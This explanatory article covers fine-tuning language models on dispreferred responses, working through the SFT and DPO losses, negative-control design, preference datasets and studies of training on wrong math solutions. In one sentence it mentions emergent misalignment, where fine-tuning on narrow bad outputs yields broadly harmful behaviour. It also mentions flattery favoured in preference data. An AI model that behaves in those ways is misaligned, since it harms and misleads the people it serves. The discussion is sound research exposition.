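# Fine-tuning on dispreferred responses: what it teaches a language model and when it works as a negative control

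## Background: dispreferred responses, training objectives and negative controls

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Many fine-tuning datasets consist of preference pairs, each containing a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or an automatic judge rated above the other. The higher-rated response is the preferred one and the other is dispreferred; dataset files usually label them "chosen" and "rejected". Developers normally train a model towards the preferred response. Researchers sometimes train on the dispreferred one instead, to check whether the quality of the good responses caused an improvement, to produce a badly behaved model to study, or to make use of mistakes. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the training uses the response and on what they compare the result with.

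### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities, a factorisation that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the basis of nearly all modern language models:

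$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before $y_t$. We write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model's probability distribution over responses. If the tokens of a three-token response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the response has probability $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. Responses of several hundred tokens have tiny probabilities, so training code uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

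The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that lowers the probability of one response must raise that of at least one other, whether or not anyone chose which. All responses also depend on the same parameters, so changing the probability of one affects similar responses too. The two responses in a preference pair are usually quite similar, since both answer the same prompt in the same language and often in the same layout.

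### Where preference pairs come from

Human raters supplied the early datasets. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a model and, at each turn, pick the more helpful and honest of two replies. For a separate harmlessness dataset, the workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so their pick is the dispreferred response. The researchers dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference. The labels were still noisy. Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

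Bai and colleagues also include a hand-written test pair about US presidential elections. In the better response, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests a Google search. The worse response is long, fluent and subtly wrong, but the team's models for predicting human choices strongly favoured it. Fine-tuning a model to imitate the worse response would train it to write full, well-organised answers and to get a few facts wrong.

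Automatic methods now produce most of the popular datasets. In the most common method that Lambert describes, a strong model scores responses from several other models, and the dataset builder pairs a high-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. In mathematics, a correct answer can serve as the preferred response and an incorrect one as the dispreferred response. Some builders rely on model size instead of judging individual responses. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models from 2025, the developers took preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and dispreferred ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family.

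"Dispreferred" can therefore mean very different things. In a dataset scored by a strong model, it may mean second best, which can still be quite good. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), experts wrote the accepted response in 91% of the 5,386 pairs, while models wrote the rejected ones, so training on the rejected responses instead of the accepted ones changes the author as well as the quality. *Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026), a study of mental-health support built on Reddit threads, uses deliberately poor responses. Its researchers first tried summarising downvoted comments, but found that the votes tracked engagement more than relevance. They then had the language model GPT-4.1 write responses based on a list of 11 harmful strategies, including emotional invalidation and misguided positivity. Findings about deliberately poor responses may not hold for a dataset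 in which the rejected answer was only second best.

### The two training losses

Training adjusts $\theta$ so as to make a number, the loss, smaller. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of given responses, so that the model imitates them. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

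where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the loss is never below zero, and it shrinks as the model finds the response more likely. The sum runs over the tokens of the response only. Developers leave the prompt out, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to write answers and not to predict users' questions. No term in the formula measures quality. Given a bad response as $y$, SFT raises the probability of the bad response by exactly the same procedure.

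Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both halves of a pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it as a shortcut for a two-stage method, in which developers first fit a reward model to human preferences and then tune the language model by reinforcement learning to earn a high reward. The second stage of the older method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

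where $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's output distribution close to that of the reference model; $\beta$ sets its strength. The best possible solution to this problem has a known formula, and Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. They also assumed that the chance of a judge preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The reward model then drops out, and the loss needs only two numbers for each pair:

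$$\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

$$\Delta_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The preferred response is $y_w$ (for "win") and the dispreferred one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). Each $\Delta$ measures how far training has moved a response away from its log-probability under the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is

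$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)$$

and training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start both $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as $\Delta_w$ pulls ahead of $\Delta_l$.

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred response by 1 and that of the dispreferred response by 4, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (-1 + 4) = 0.3$. The loss drops to about 0.55, although the model has become less likely to write the preferred response. Lambert reports that both probabilities often fall in practice. DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong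 way round, measured against the reference. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

### Imitating, penalising and swapping

"Training on a dispreferred response" can mean any of three procedures. Imitation uses the dispreferred response $y_l$ as the target in the SFT loss. Penalty training lowers the probability of $y_l$, most simply by reversing the sign of the SFT loss. Swapping exchanges $y_l$ and the preferred response $y_w$ in the DPO loss, so training treats the worse response as the better one.

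| Training run | Push on the dispreferred response | Push on the preferred response |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | none directly | up |
| SFT on dispreferred responses (imitation) | up | none directly |
| Penalty on dispreferred responses | down | none directly |
| DPO on ordinary pairs | down relative to the preferred | up relative to the dispreferred |
| DPO on swapped pairs | up relative to the preferred | down relative to the dispreferred |

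Fine-tuning on a dispreferred response can indirectly change the probability of the preferred one, because the model uses the same parameters to produce both. For example, a model trained to imitate a mediocre answer to a chemistry question may well become more likely to write a good one too.

Imitation and swapping both favour the worse response, but the model learns different things from them. Imitation reinforces everything in the response, including its language, layout, true sentences and errors. In a swapped pair, whatever the two responses share tends to cancel in the subtraction, so the model learns mainly from their differences. If the dispreferred response is a decent answer with one mistake, a model trained by imitation learns mostly to give decent answers, while swapping mostly teaches it to make the mistake.

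Penalty training has the opposite weakness, since it makes the good grammar less likely along with the mistake. Reversing the sign of the SFT loss also leaves it with no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. The loss therefore keeps falling long after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text. Unlikelihood training, a form of penalty training covered in its own section below, uses a loss that cannot fall below zero.

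In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples several answers to a question, and an automatic verifier returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one (*ReSyn*, 2026). The update then makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. These answers are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the model being trained. Responses from elsewhere, such as another model or a human writer, are off-policy. RLVR therefore penalises mistakes that the model actually makes, whereas a penalty on an off-policy response may lower the probability of text that the model would hardly ever have written.

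### What a negative control is for

A negative control is a run that is identical to the main run but without the supposed cause, so the effect should be absent. Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025), in *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, illustrate the idea with a search for drugs against biofilm, the protective layer that some bacteria build around themselves. The experimenters add a candidate compound to some wells of a plate. Other wells are the negative control and get no compound, so the biofilm should grow undisturbed. A third group is a positive control, in which the effect is known to be present. These wells get an antibiotic that is known to stop growth completely, which shows that the set-up can detect inhibition. If either control gives an unexpected result, the results for the candidate compounds are unreliable.

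Epidemiologists often cannot assign treatments, so they test their methods on comparisons in which a real effect would be implausible. *Long COVID after breakthrough SARS-CoV-2 infection* checks whether breakthrough infection appeared to raise the risk of ingrown toenails. It also compares about 605,000 people who had their influenza vaccine on an odd-numbered day of the month with about 571,000 who had it on an even-numbered day. A difference in either comparison would have pointed to a fault in the method. As a positive control, the study confirmed that its method reproduced the known link between infection and fatigue.

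*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a negative control. It must have no causal link to the outcome (or the exposure) under study, and it must be subject to the same biases as the comparison of interest. Researchers often neglect the second condition. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% gave a reason for thinking the biases were shared. A null result can also mislead, because the study may be too small to detect anything or because opposite biases may cancel.

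Both conditions apply to fine-tuning. The control data must lack the supposed cause, such as the superior quality of the preferred responses. They must also reproduce the other effects of fine-tuning, which requires a matched control with the same prompts, format and amount of data as the run it is compared with. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) comes close to this. Apart from the random seed, its training runs differ only in the preference file, and ten control runs use the same pairs with their original labels.

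### OpenAI's control models of 2021

An early example from OpenAI is Solaiman and Dennison's (2021) *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 80 questions with carefully written answers that reflected a chosen set of values. Because they suspected that good prose alone might improve a model's output, they also fine-tuned a second set of models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, chosen without regard to stance and matched in length to the 80 answers.

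The suspicion was partly right, because the control models' toxicity scores fell between those of the untouched models and those of the models trained on the chosen values. Part of the improvement therefore came from good text of any kind. On other measures, the control data had little effect. For example, the words that the control models most often attached to religious and racial groups were much like those from the untouched models and still included slurs.

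OpenAI's accompanying post, *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), describes the control data as similar in "size and writing style", but the formats differed. The values dataset and every test prompt used a question-and-answer format, while the control dataset consisted of separate passages. Some of the remaining gap between the two sets of models may therefore reflect practice in answering questions.

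### Removing the cause and reversing it

Dispreferred responses are closely matched to preferred ones, because they come with the same prompts and usually in the same format. But a negative control must also remove the supposed cause. A run on random labels, or on pairs of equal quality, does this, whereas a run on dispreferred responses may reverse the cause and so have effects of its own.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran both kinds of negative control in a small experiment on formatting. They counted the bold section headings in a model's responses, which averaged 5.9 before training. The average rose to 81.1 after DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two. It was 6.1 when both responses had three headings, so preference training by itself had almost no effect on the count. It fell to 1.1 when the pairs were swapped. Geng and colleagues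 call both the equal and the swapped runs negative controls, but only the equal pairs leave the model near its starting point. The preference for more headings raised the average by 75 compared with the equal pairs. A comparison with the swapped pairs would overstate the effect as 80, because it also counts the decrease caused by the reversed preference.

To remove the cause in a negative control for DPO, the two responses in each pair have to differ in everything except the quality under test. If they were identical word for word, the DPO loss would be constant and the model would not train, so the control would just be the original model.

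A dispreferred run can still be informative. Suppose a base model scores 50 on a test, 62 after SFT on preferred responses, and 60 after SFT on the dispreferred responses to the same prompts. Without the second run, a researcher would credit all 12 points of improvement to the quality of the preferred responses. But the dispreferred responses produced a 10-point gain, so only 2 points can be credited to the preference, and only if scores vary by less than 2 points across repeated runs with different seeds. The other 10 come from something both sets of responses supply, perhaps the answer format or practice on the topic.

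Now suppose that the dispreferred run had scored 50. The preference might still not account for the full 12 points, because the format might have added 10 points and the bad content taken 10 away. Epidemiologists warn that opposite biases can cancel in this way. We could distinguish these possibilities by adding a run with the cause removed, but not from the dispreferred run alone.

Each experiment in the following sections is open to three readings:

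- **Sound control.** The run on dispreferred responses matches the main run in everything but the supposed cause, and the comparison isolates what that cause contributed.
- **Model organism.** The run produces a model with a harmful trait that researchers can then study, much as biologists study disease in mice. The bad data are the treatment here, and the experiment needs a control of its own. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad outputs.
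- **Side effect of fine-tuning.** The model changes, but it would have changed in the same way after a similar amount of training on neutral data, and the badness of the responses had nothing to do with it.

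## Imitating the rejected half of an ordinary preference dataset

The simplest way to fine-tune on dispreferred responses is to apply SFT to the "rejected" column of an existing public preference dataset. How much this reveals as a matched control depends on how much the rejected responses differ from the chosen ones. In HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two widely used datasets, they are often similar.

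### Where the responses come from

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless") from crowdworkers. Nearly all the responses came from models with 52 billion parameters, and both responses in a pair could come from the same model. The dataset grew in three stages. The first has 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The second added 52,000 for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. In that stage, the model wrote several candidates for each reply, usually 16, and an automatic scorer selected which ones the worker saw. The third has 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, with responses from models already trained on earlier feedback. Many of the rejected responses in the later stages had therefore already scored higher than other candidates, or came from a model trained to please the same workers.

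For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions from six datasets and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from GPT-4 down to the much weaker Alpaca-7B and included several sizes of the same model family, so that a given writing style would appear at different levels of quality. GPT-4 then scored every response. To turn the scores into pairs, dataset builders take the response with the highest overall score as "chosen" and one of the other three at random as "rejected" (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, 2025). The rejected response is therefore the second best of the four about a third of the time.

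Some rejected responses are acceptable. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu et al., 2026) includes an UltraFeedback pair in which the user asks the assistant how it has been. The chosen response explains that an AI has no feelings and offers help. The rejected one is "I'm doing well, thank you for asking! How about you?" GPT-4 gave both 7 out of 10. Other pairs are clear-cut. In one, the user asks how many chloroplasts hyenas have. The chosen response explains that animals have none (10 points), while the rejected one says around 100 (2 points). In about half of UltraFeedback's pairs, the scores differ by roughly a point or less. SFT on the rejected half would train a model mostly on ordinary answers, with a few falsehoods like the one about hyenas.

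### How reliable the labels are

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers 63% of the time, which suggests that many HH-RLHF labels could have gone the other way. Bai and colleagues didn't expect the workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses with broken web links.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tried to correct such labels. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped every pair that the model ranked the other way. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a dataset of human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. They ran DPO on the original and the flipped labels, starting from an SFT model based on Qwen2.5-3B, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each resulting model's responses with the SFT model's. On HH-RLHF the win rate rose from 51.0% with the original labels to 55.7% with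 the flipped ones. On TL;DR it rose from 59.4% to 60.2%. With about 4,000 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 0.8 points on each rate, so only the gain on HH-RLHF is clear.

Xu and colleagues conclude only that flipping corrected more labels than it spoiled. The result doesn't prove that a quarter of the labels were wrong. The reward model was trained on the same labels it was later used to correct, so flipping mostly made them fit the majority pattern. DPO may work better with consistent labels even where the minority labels had merit.

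UltraFeedback's labels have a different weakness. GPT-4 scored all four responses together on specific aspects such as honesty, but it gave overall scores to one response at a time, which Cui and colleagues suspect made those scores less consistent. A reward model that used the overall scores predicted human choices less well on one of four test sets (62.0% against 65.2%) and about equally well on the others.

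Wrong labels shrink the difference between the two halves. Suppose the better response in a pair is on average $\delta$ points better than the worse one, and a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, regardless of how close the pair is. The average quality of the chosen half then exceeds that of the rejected half by

$$(1-p)\,\delta - p\,\delta = (1-2p)\,\delta$$

If a quarter of the labels are wrong, half of the average difference in quality between the chosen and rejected responses disappears. The real loss is probably smaller, because judges make most of their mistakes on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong label has little effect on the average.

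Even consistent labels may reward something other than quality. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of flattery in language models, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from UltraFeedback and two other preference datasets. The preferred responses contained significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than the dispreferred ones. A model that imitates the rejected half may be a little less flattering on requests like these, which many people would consider an improvement.

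### What SFT on one half does to the other

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the preferred responses from HH-RLHF. During training, the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses rose by comparable amounts. Some rejected responses ended up more probable than their preferred counterparts.

Hong and colleagues attribute the rise to the SFT loss, which has no term that lowers the probability of rejected responses. That explains why nothing stopped the rise, but its source must be what preferred and rejected responses have in common. Suppose 90 of a rejected response's 100 tokens could appear in any reply in the dataset, such as polite openings, ordinary grammar and words from the question. If SFT on preferred responses raises the log-probability of each of those 90 tokens by 0.1 and lowers that of each of the other 10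 by 0.2, the response's total log-probability rises by $9 - 2 = 7$. OPT-350M had not been trained as a chat assistant, so it had a lot of this common material to learn.

The same should hold in reverse, since the rejected half supplies topic, format, typical length and tone just as well. Hong and colleagues did not run the reverse experiment, and they measured probabilities in one small model, not answer quality. Other work also suggests that a model learns the general form of an answer from almost any reasonable set of answers. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) trained models on responses alone, with the instructions removed. These models won 43.3% of comparisons against models trained on instructions and responses together, where 50% would be parity. In case the "user" and "assistant" tags revealed the format, the paper also tested replacing them with arbitrary letters,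 which lowered the figure only to 41.8%.

SFT on preferred responses may still teach a model something about how they differ from rejected ones. In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter translation model on the better translations from 18,000 pairs. Its translations barely changed on COMET, a standard measure of translation quality, but the share of test cases in which it assigned the higher probability to the translation experts preferred rose from 53.25% to 58.50%. The evidence is thin, because the test had only 400 source sentences and each percentage therefore has a standard error of about 2.5 points. In a 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the same training lowered the figure from 59.50% to 57.25%.

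### Comparisons of SFT on each half

In a closely related comparison on UltraFeedback, Pang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the preferred responses alone, and then on the preferred and rejected responses together. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge (here GPT-4.1) compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4-Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

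| Training | LLaMA-3-8B, length-controlled (%) | LLaMA-3-8B, raw (%) | Mistral-7B, length-controlled (%) | Mistral-7B, raw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73 | 10.19 | 2.39 | 1.24 |
| SFT on preferred responses | 0.27 | 1.74 | 2.86 | 2.61 |
| SFT on both halves | 0.19 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 1.86 |
| DPO on the pairs | 9.37 | 16.77 | 5.14 | 4.72 |

Adding the rejected responses lowered every score slightly. Out of 805 comparisons, wins fell from 14 to 10 for LLaMA and from 21 to 15 for Mistral, which is within sampling error. All four SFT models lose nearly every comparison, so the benchmark can barely distinguish them. The mixture also halves any effect of the rejected responses and supplies two answers per prompt instead of one.

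More strikingly, LLaMA fell from 82 wins to 14 after imitating only the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, so there was no improvement to explain with a negative control. Pang and colleagues suggest that the dataset's builders chose its responses for comparison, not as examples to imitate.

Very few studies appear to directly compare SFT on only the preferred responses with SFT on only the dispreferred responses for ordinary chat data. Such comparisons are easier to find for mathematics and for answers that people deliberately wrote badly. Two other designs approximate this comparison.

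Geng and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on responses from Qwen models of different sizes. The model improved only when the responses came from a stronger model, and the gains rose steadily with that model's strength. If this holds for UltraFeedback, whose responses come from models available in 2023, SFT on the rejected half could still improve a weak model, while SFT on even the preferred half could make a newer one worse. Preference training is less sensitive to the absolute quality of the responses. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) built subsets of UltraFeedback from the strongest, middling and weakest models' responses and found that overall performance after preference training differed little between them.

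*GraphForge* (2026), a study of AI agents doing office work, has a better-matched design. Its researchers had one model attempt each task up to four times. They then fine-tuned that model on one attempt at each of the same 462 tasks, using either the attempt rated best by a judge with a detailed rubric or one picked at random. On GDPVal, a benchmark of professional tasks, training on the best attempts gained 7.2 and 11.0 Elo points in two comparisons with the starting model, while training on random attempts lost 9.0 and 9.5. Authorship and format can't explain the difference, because every attempt came from the same model. But the difference is small, equivalent to win rates of 51–52% for the best attempts and just under 49% for the random ones. A third run used a judge that saw the rubric but not the evidence to check against it, and gained 34.1 and 25.3 points. Because a less informed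 judge led to much larger gains, the gap between best and random may be partly noise.

### When the rejected half makes a useful control

The teaching code that accompanies Lambert's book also uses random selection as its baseline, pairing each run on reward-selected answers with a run on random ones. If the selected answers do no better, either the reward model or the set of answers is supplying no useful signal. For SFT on a preference pair, the random baseline picks one of the two responses by coin toss, so its average quality lies midway between the chosen and rejected halves. Using the rejected half instead doubles the gap in average quality from the chosen half, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

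The two responses still have to differ enough in quality, and UltraFeedback's usual pairs may not. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compared ways of choosing the two responses to the same prompts. Preference training on the original pairs raised the average score on four benchmarks by 0.037, from a starting average of 0.506. Randomly chosen pairs raised it by 0.046, and two methods that select pairs with a wide quality gap raised it by 0.111 and 0.137. Pang and colleagues likewise found that DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs worked better the further apart the two responses' scores were. These results are for preference training, but an SFT control could also use only pairs with wide gaps, after a second judge has confirmed the labels.

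The preferred and rejected responses also need to be matched for length, because if the rejected ones are shorter, a model trained on them may do worse only because it learned to write less. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024), models trained on only the shortest responses in a dataset lost at least 79% of comparisons with models trained on all of it. Having fewer examples was not the reason, since training on 1,000 long responses from one of the datasets gave better average scores than training on all 52,000.

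Training with more random seeds lets the comparison detect smaller effects. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4 points, so a true difference of 2 points could easily go unnoticed. With five seeds for each half, the standard error falls to $\sqrt{2/5}$, about 0.6 points.

When the quality gap is wide, the lengths match and the seeds agree, equal scores imply that the better content added little on that benchmark. If the gap is narrow, equal scores show only that the two halves are alike. To check whether the benchmark can detect bad data at all, a positive control adds a third run on the same prompts, with responses of the same length that someone has deliberately made worse. If that run scores as well as the others, the benchmark cannot detect the difference in quality, and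 the result for the rejected half is not evidence about whether quality matters.

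## Imitating wrong solutions to reasoning problems

Fine-tuning on wrong solutions to math problems is hard to use as a negative control, because a wrong final answer is poor evidence of bad reasoning. The contrast between right and wrong solutions seems cleaner than in ordinary chat data, where a rejected response is often nearly as good as the chosen one, because a program can check each final answer against a reference answer. Developers who fine-tune on reasoning traces, the worked steps that a model writes before its final answer, usually keep only the correct traces. Several groups have fine-tuned models on the discarded traces and found that the models learn a lot from them.

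### Correct and wrong traces from one teacher

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen3-8B solve problems from OpenMathReasoning, a mathematics dataset, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They labelled a trace correct if its final answer matched the reference and wrong if it didn't. They discarded traces longer than 8,192 tokens and drew equal numbers of correct and wrong ones, about 3,600 of each for mathematics and about 8,700 of each for MMLU. They then applied SFT to five models: the 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run made 20 passes over the correct traces, the wrong traces, or both.

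The scores for Qwen2.5-7B after training on mathematics, in per cent, were:

| Test | Starting model | Correct traces | Wrong traces | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 40.95 | 53.51 | 53.48 | 52.66 |
| MMLU | 55.80 | 61.03 | 73.11 | 72.24 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, up to ten options) | 26.56 | 32.70 | 53.74 | 53.71 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 51.10 | 60.58 | 71.73 | 70.84 |
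| ACPBench (planning) | 28.77 | 33.38 | 38.98 | 38.27 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 57.29 | 68.60 | 71.81 | 72.06 |

On mathematics, fine-tuning on wrong traces worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. It worked much better outside mathematics, adding 27 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 6 for correct traces. The pattern held in all five models, and fine-tuning on wrong traces gave scores 10 to 15 points higher on the average of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH.

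The mathematics averages for the other models look less even. Training on correct traces gave an average 4.5 points higher than training on wrong traces in the 14-billion-parameter model, but 2.1 points lower in the 32-billion-parameter one. One of the four tests, AMC, has only 40 problems, so a few lucky answers can move the average by a couple of points. Without AMC, training on correct traces gives the higher average in all five models, by at most 1.8 points.

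Training on MMLU gave a weaker version of the same result. On the general tests, which now resembled the training data, Qwen models trained on correct traces scored 2.3 to 5.0 points higher than those trained on wrong ones. On mathematics, training on wrong traces gave an advantage of 3.0 and 3.6 points in the two smaller Qwen models and no advantage in the two larger ones.

The wrong-trace run works as a negative control only if the wrong traces lack correct reasoning. Otherwise, the mathematics result doesn't show that correct reasoning contributed almost nothing to the 12.5-point improvement.

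### Why the checker marked the traces wrong

Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each wrong trace to one of nine error categories. For mathematics, it put 2,599 of the 3,660 traces (71%) under "Evaluation System". The prompt, given in the paper's appendix, limits this category to cases where the reference answer was incorrect or the checker failed to parse a correct response. Gemini therefore judged that most of the "wrong" mathematics traces had nothing wrong with them. It attributed the other 1,061 to faults in the traces themselves, such as misunderstanding the problem (435) or a logical error (195).

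Gemini may have missed some mistakes, since they can be hard to spot in a long, plausible solution. But even if half of its "Evaluation System" labels were wrong, over a third of the supposedly wrong solutions would still be correct.

For MMLU, only 23% of the wrong traces fell into the same category, while 47% contained logical errors. The wrong MMLU traces were therefore more often really wrong, and their advantage outside their own domain was much smaller. We would expect this if mislabelled correct solutions explained part of the effect, although the two comparisons use different tests.

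Even a trace with a real mistake can contain a lot of good reasoning. In an example from the paper, the problem is to find a driver's average speed from a graph of the distance he travelled between 6 and 11 a.m. The trace misreads the scale of the vertical axis and gets 320 miles instead of 160. It then works out that the trip took five hours, checks the total by adding up the hourly distances, and correctly divides 320 by five, which gives 64 miles per hour instead of 32. A model that imitates this trace practices reading a problem, setting up a calculation and checking it, although it also imitates the misreading of the axis.

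### Do diverse errors prevent overfitting?

Tian and colleagues explain the advantage differently. They argue that correct solutions follow a few standard patterns, which a model quickly overfits, while wrong solutions fail in many different ways, so the model has to learn more general features. They point out that the training loss falls more slowly on wrong solutions. Models trained on wrong solutions are also less certain of their next token than models trained on correct ones. The average entropy of their predictions, a measure of this uncertainty, was about 36% higher during the reasoning steps, and these models wrote "wait", "maybe" and "but" more often.

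A simpler explanation would also fit these measurements. Hard problems lead to hesitant solutions that are difficult to predict, whether or not the final answer is right. A model that imitates such solutions would learn to hesitate too.

The scores during training also count against overfitting as the main cause. If the correct traces had gradually damaged the model's general ability, its MMLU-Pro score should have fallen as training went on. Instead, Qwen2.5-7B's score with correct traces rose from 30.3% after five passes to 32.7% after twenty. With wrong traces it was already 44.0% after five passes, so most of the gap appeared early.

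The error categories also don't support error diversity as the explanation. Nearly three quarters of the wrong mathematics traces fall into one category, while the wrong MMLU traces are spread more evenly, so MMLU should have shown the larger effect if diversity were the cause. Instead, wrong mathematics traces led by an average of 12.0 points on the general tests, and wrong MMLU traces led by only 2.0 points on mathematics.

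Part of the argument may survive in another form. Tian and colleagues also designed a training method, GLOW, that gives more weight to examples the model is learning slowly. The weight of an example is

$$w = a\,\big(1 - \sigma(b\,\Delta)\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the amount by which the example's loss fell over the previous pass, $\sigma$ is the squashing function from the DPO loss, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. With $b = 12$, an example whose loss didn't change gets a weight of $0.5a$, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 gets about $0.23a$. Applied to the mixed mathematics data, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU-Pro score from 53.71% to 55.77%. The formula doesn't use the correctness of the answer at all, yet in a 3-billion-parameter model most of the examples with the highest weights were wrong traces. Examples that are slow to learn may be useful, and wrong traces may simply include more of them.

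### The format of the answer

A model can also lose marks on a multiple-choice test by writing its answer in a form the scoring program can't read. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.49% on MMLU but 0.47% on MMLU-Pro. Random guessing among ten options would give about 10%, so the MMLU-Pro score almost certainly means the program found no usable answer in most responses. After training on wrong mathematics traces, the model scored 36.22% on MMLU-Pro. It can't have learned that much law or biology from mathematics problems, so much of the gain must come from answering in a readable form.

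In a more striking case, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on correct mathematics traces from Qwen3-14B, and the model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 9.2% to 1.1% (*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*). The model hadn't become worse at everything, since its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, hardly moved (77.1% to 77.5%). Reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems raised the MMLU-Pro score to 45.7%.

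The same problem may have held back the models that Tian and colleagues trained on correct mathematics traces. Every trace in the correct set ends with an answer that the checker could read and match, so the endings are probably quite uniform. After 20 passes over them, a model may write a number or an expression even where the test requires a letter. The wrong set includes answers that the checker failed to parse, so its endings may vary more. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro give some support to this explanation. It scored 53.74% after training on wrong mathematics traces, 53.71% on the mixture, and 53.22% on correct MMLU traces, which do end in letters. These scores may all be close to what the model can achieve once it answers in the right form, in which case the 32.70% it scored after training on correct mathematics traces is the odd result.

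This remains a conjecture, because Tian and colleagues don't report how many responses had no readable answer. Two easy tests would be counting those responses and rescoring all the responses with a more lenient program, which should shrink the gap if format is the cause.

### Length and difficulty

Sorting traces by their final answer also sorts them by difficulty, since a model fails more often on hard problems, which also tend to need longer solutions. Tian and colleagues equalised the number of traces but don't report matching them by problem, or by length within the 8,192-token limit. If the correct traces averaged 3,000 tokens and the wrong ones 5,000, 3,600 of each would contain 10.8 million and 18 million tokens respectively, and the model trained on wrong traces would have seen two thirds more text.

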